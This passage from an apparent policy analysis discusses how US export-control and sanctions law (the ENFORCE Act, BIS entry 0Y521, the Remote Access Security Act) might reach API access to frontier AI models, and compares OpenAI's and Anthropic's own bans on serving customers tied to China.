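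The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in May 2024, would have given BIS broader power to control exports of AI systems that pose a serious risk to national security. Its interim definition of these systems depended partly on what they could do, such as making it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Defining systems by capability avoids relying on compute thresholds that become outdated, but someone has to test each model and decide whether it qualifies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but it never became law. Even if it had, it would not have clearly settled whether an API call exports a model.

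BIS could also list models without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests entry 0Y521, a temporary category for items BIS wants to control before it writes a permanent entry. BIS would publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so developers would know in advance which models need a license. Anthropic had no such notice in June 2026. But a listing would again raise the question of whether an API call exports the model.

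One advantage of sanctions law is that the Treasury Department would not have to classify an API call as an export to restrict it. The department's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. But the law behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the clearest authority over API access. IAPS argues that this isn't necessarily a reason to remove SaaS from the bill. Congress could instead specify which models and services BIS may control, so that the government relies less on powers meant for something else. The House text does not specify them, beyond requiring a finding of serious risk.

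### AI companies' own bans

Some AI companies already refuse to serve customers whom a license rule would cover. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. The block is based on location, so a Chinese firm's office in Singapore could still use the API.

In September 2025, Anthropic began barring companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its services, including China. This ownership test applies wherever the customer operates.

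Anthropic's test differs slightly from BIS's headquarters test, which depends on a firm's ultimate parent. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20 percent of a Singapore firm, and local investors own the rest. Anthropic's test would cover the firm if the Chinese shares are added together, because they total 60 percent. But the firm may have no ultimate parent, in which case BIS's test would not cover it. Neither test would cover a firm with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder that controls it informally, though Anthropic can refuse a customer for other reasons.

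A company's ban needs no new law, and the company can change it overnight. The ban is also stricter than any of the license rules. The software firm would lose access to Claude however little it used the model, whereas BIS's threshold would exempt the firm even if API use counted as remote access. The firm would have no license to apply for, although it could go to a competitor with looser terms.

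Enforcement depends on what the provider can learn about its customers. Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China when it detected the three copying campaigns, but the developers behind them gained access through fraudulent accounts and resellers. A software firm that gives its real name and owner is much easier to exclude.
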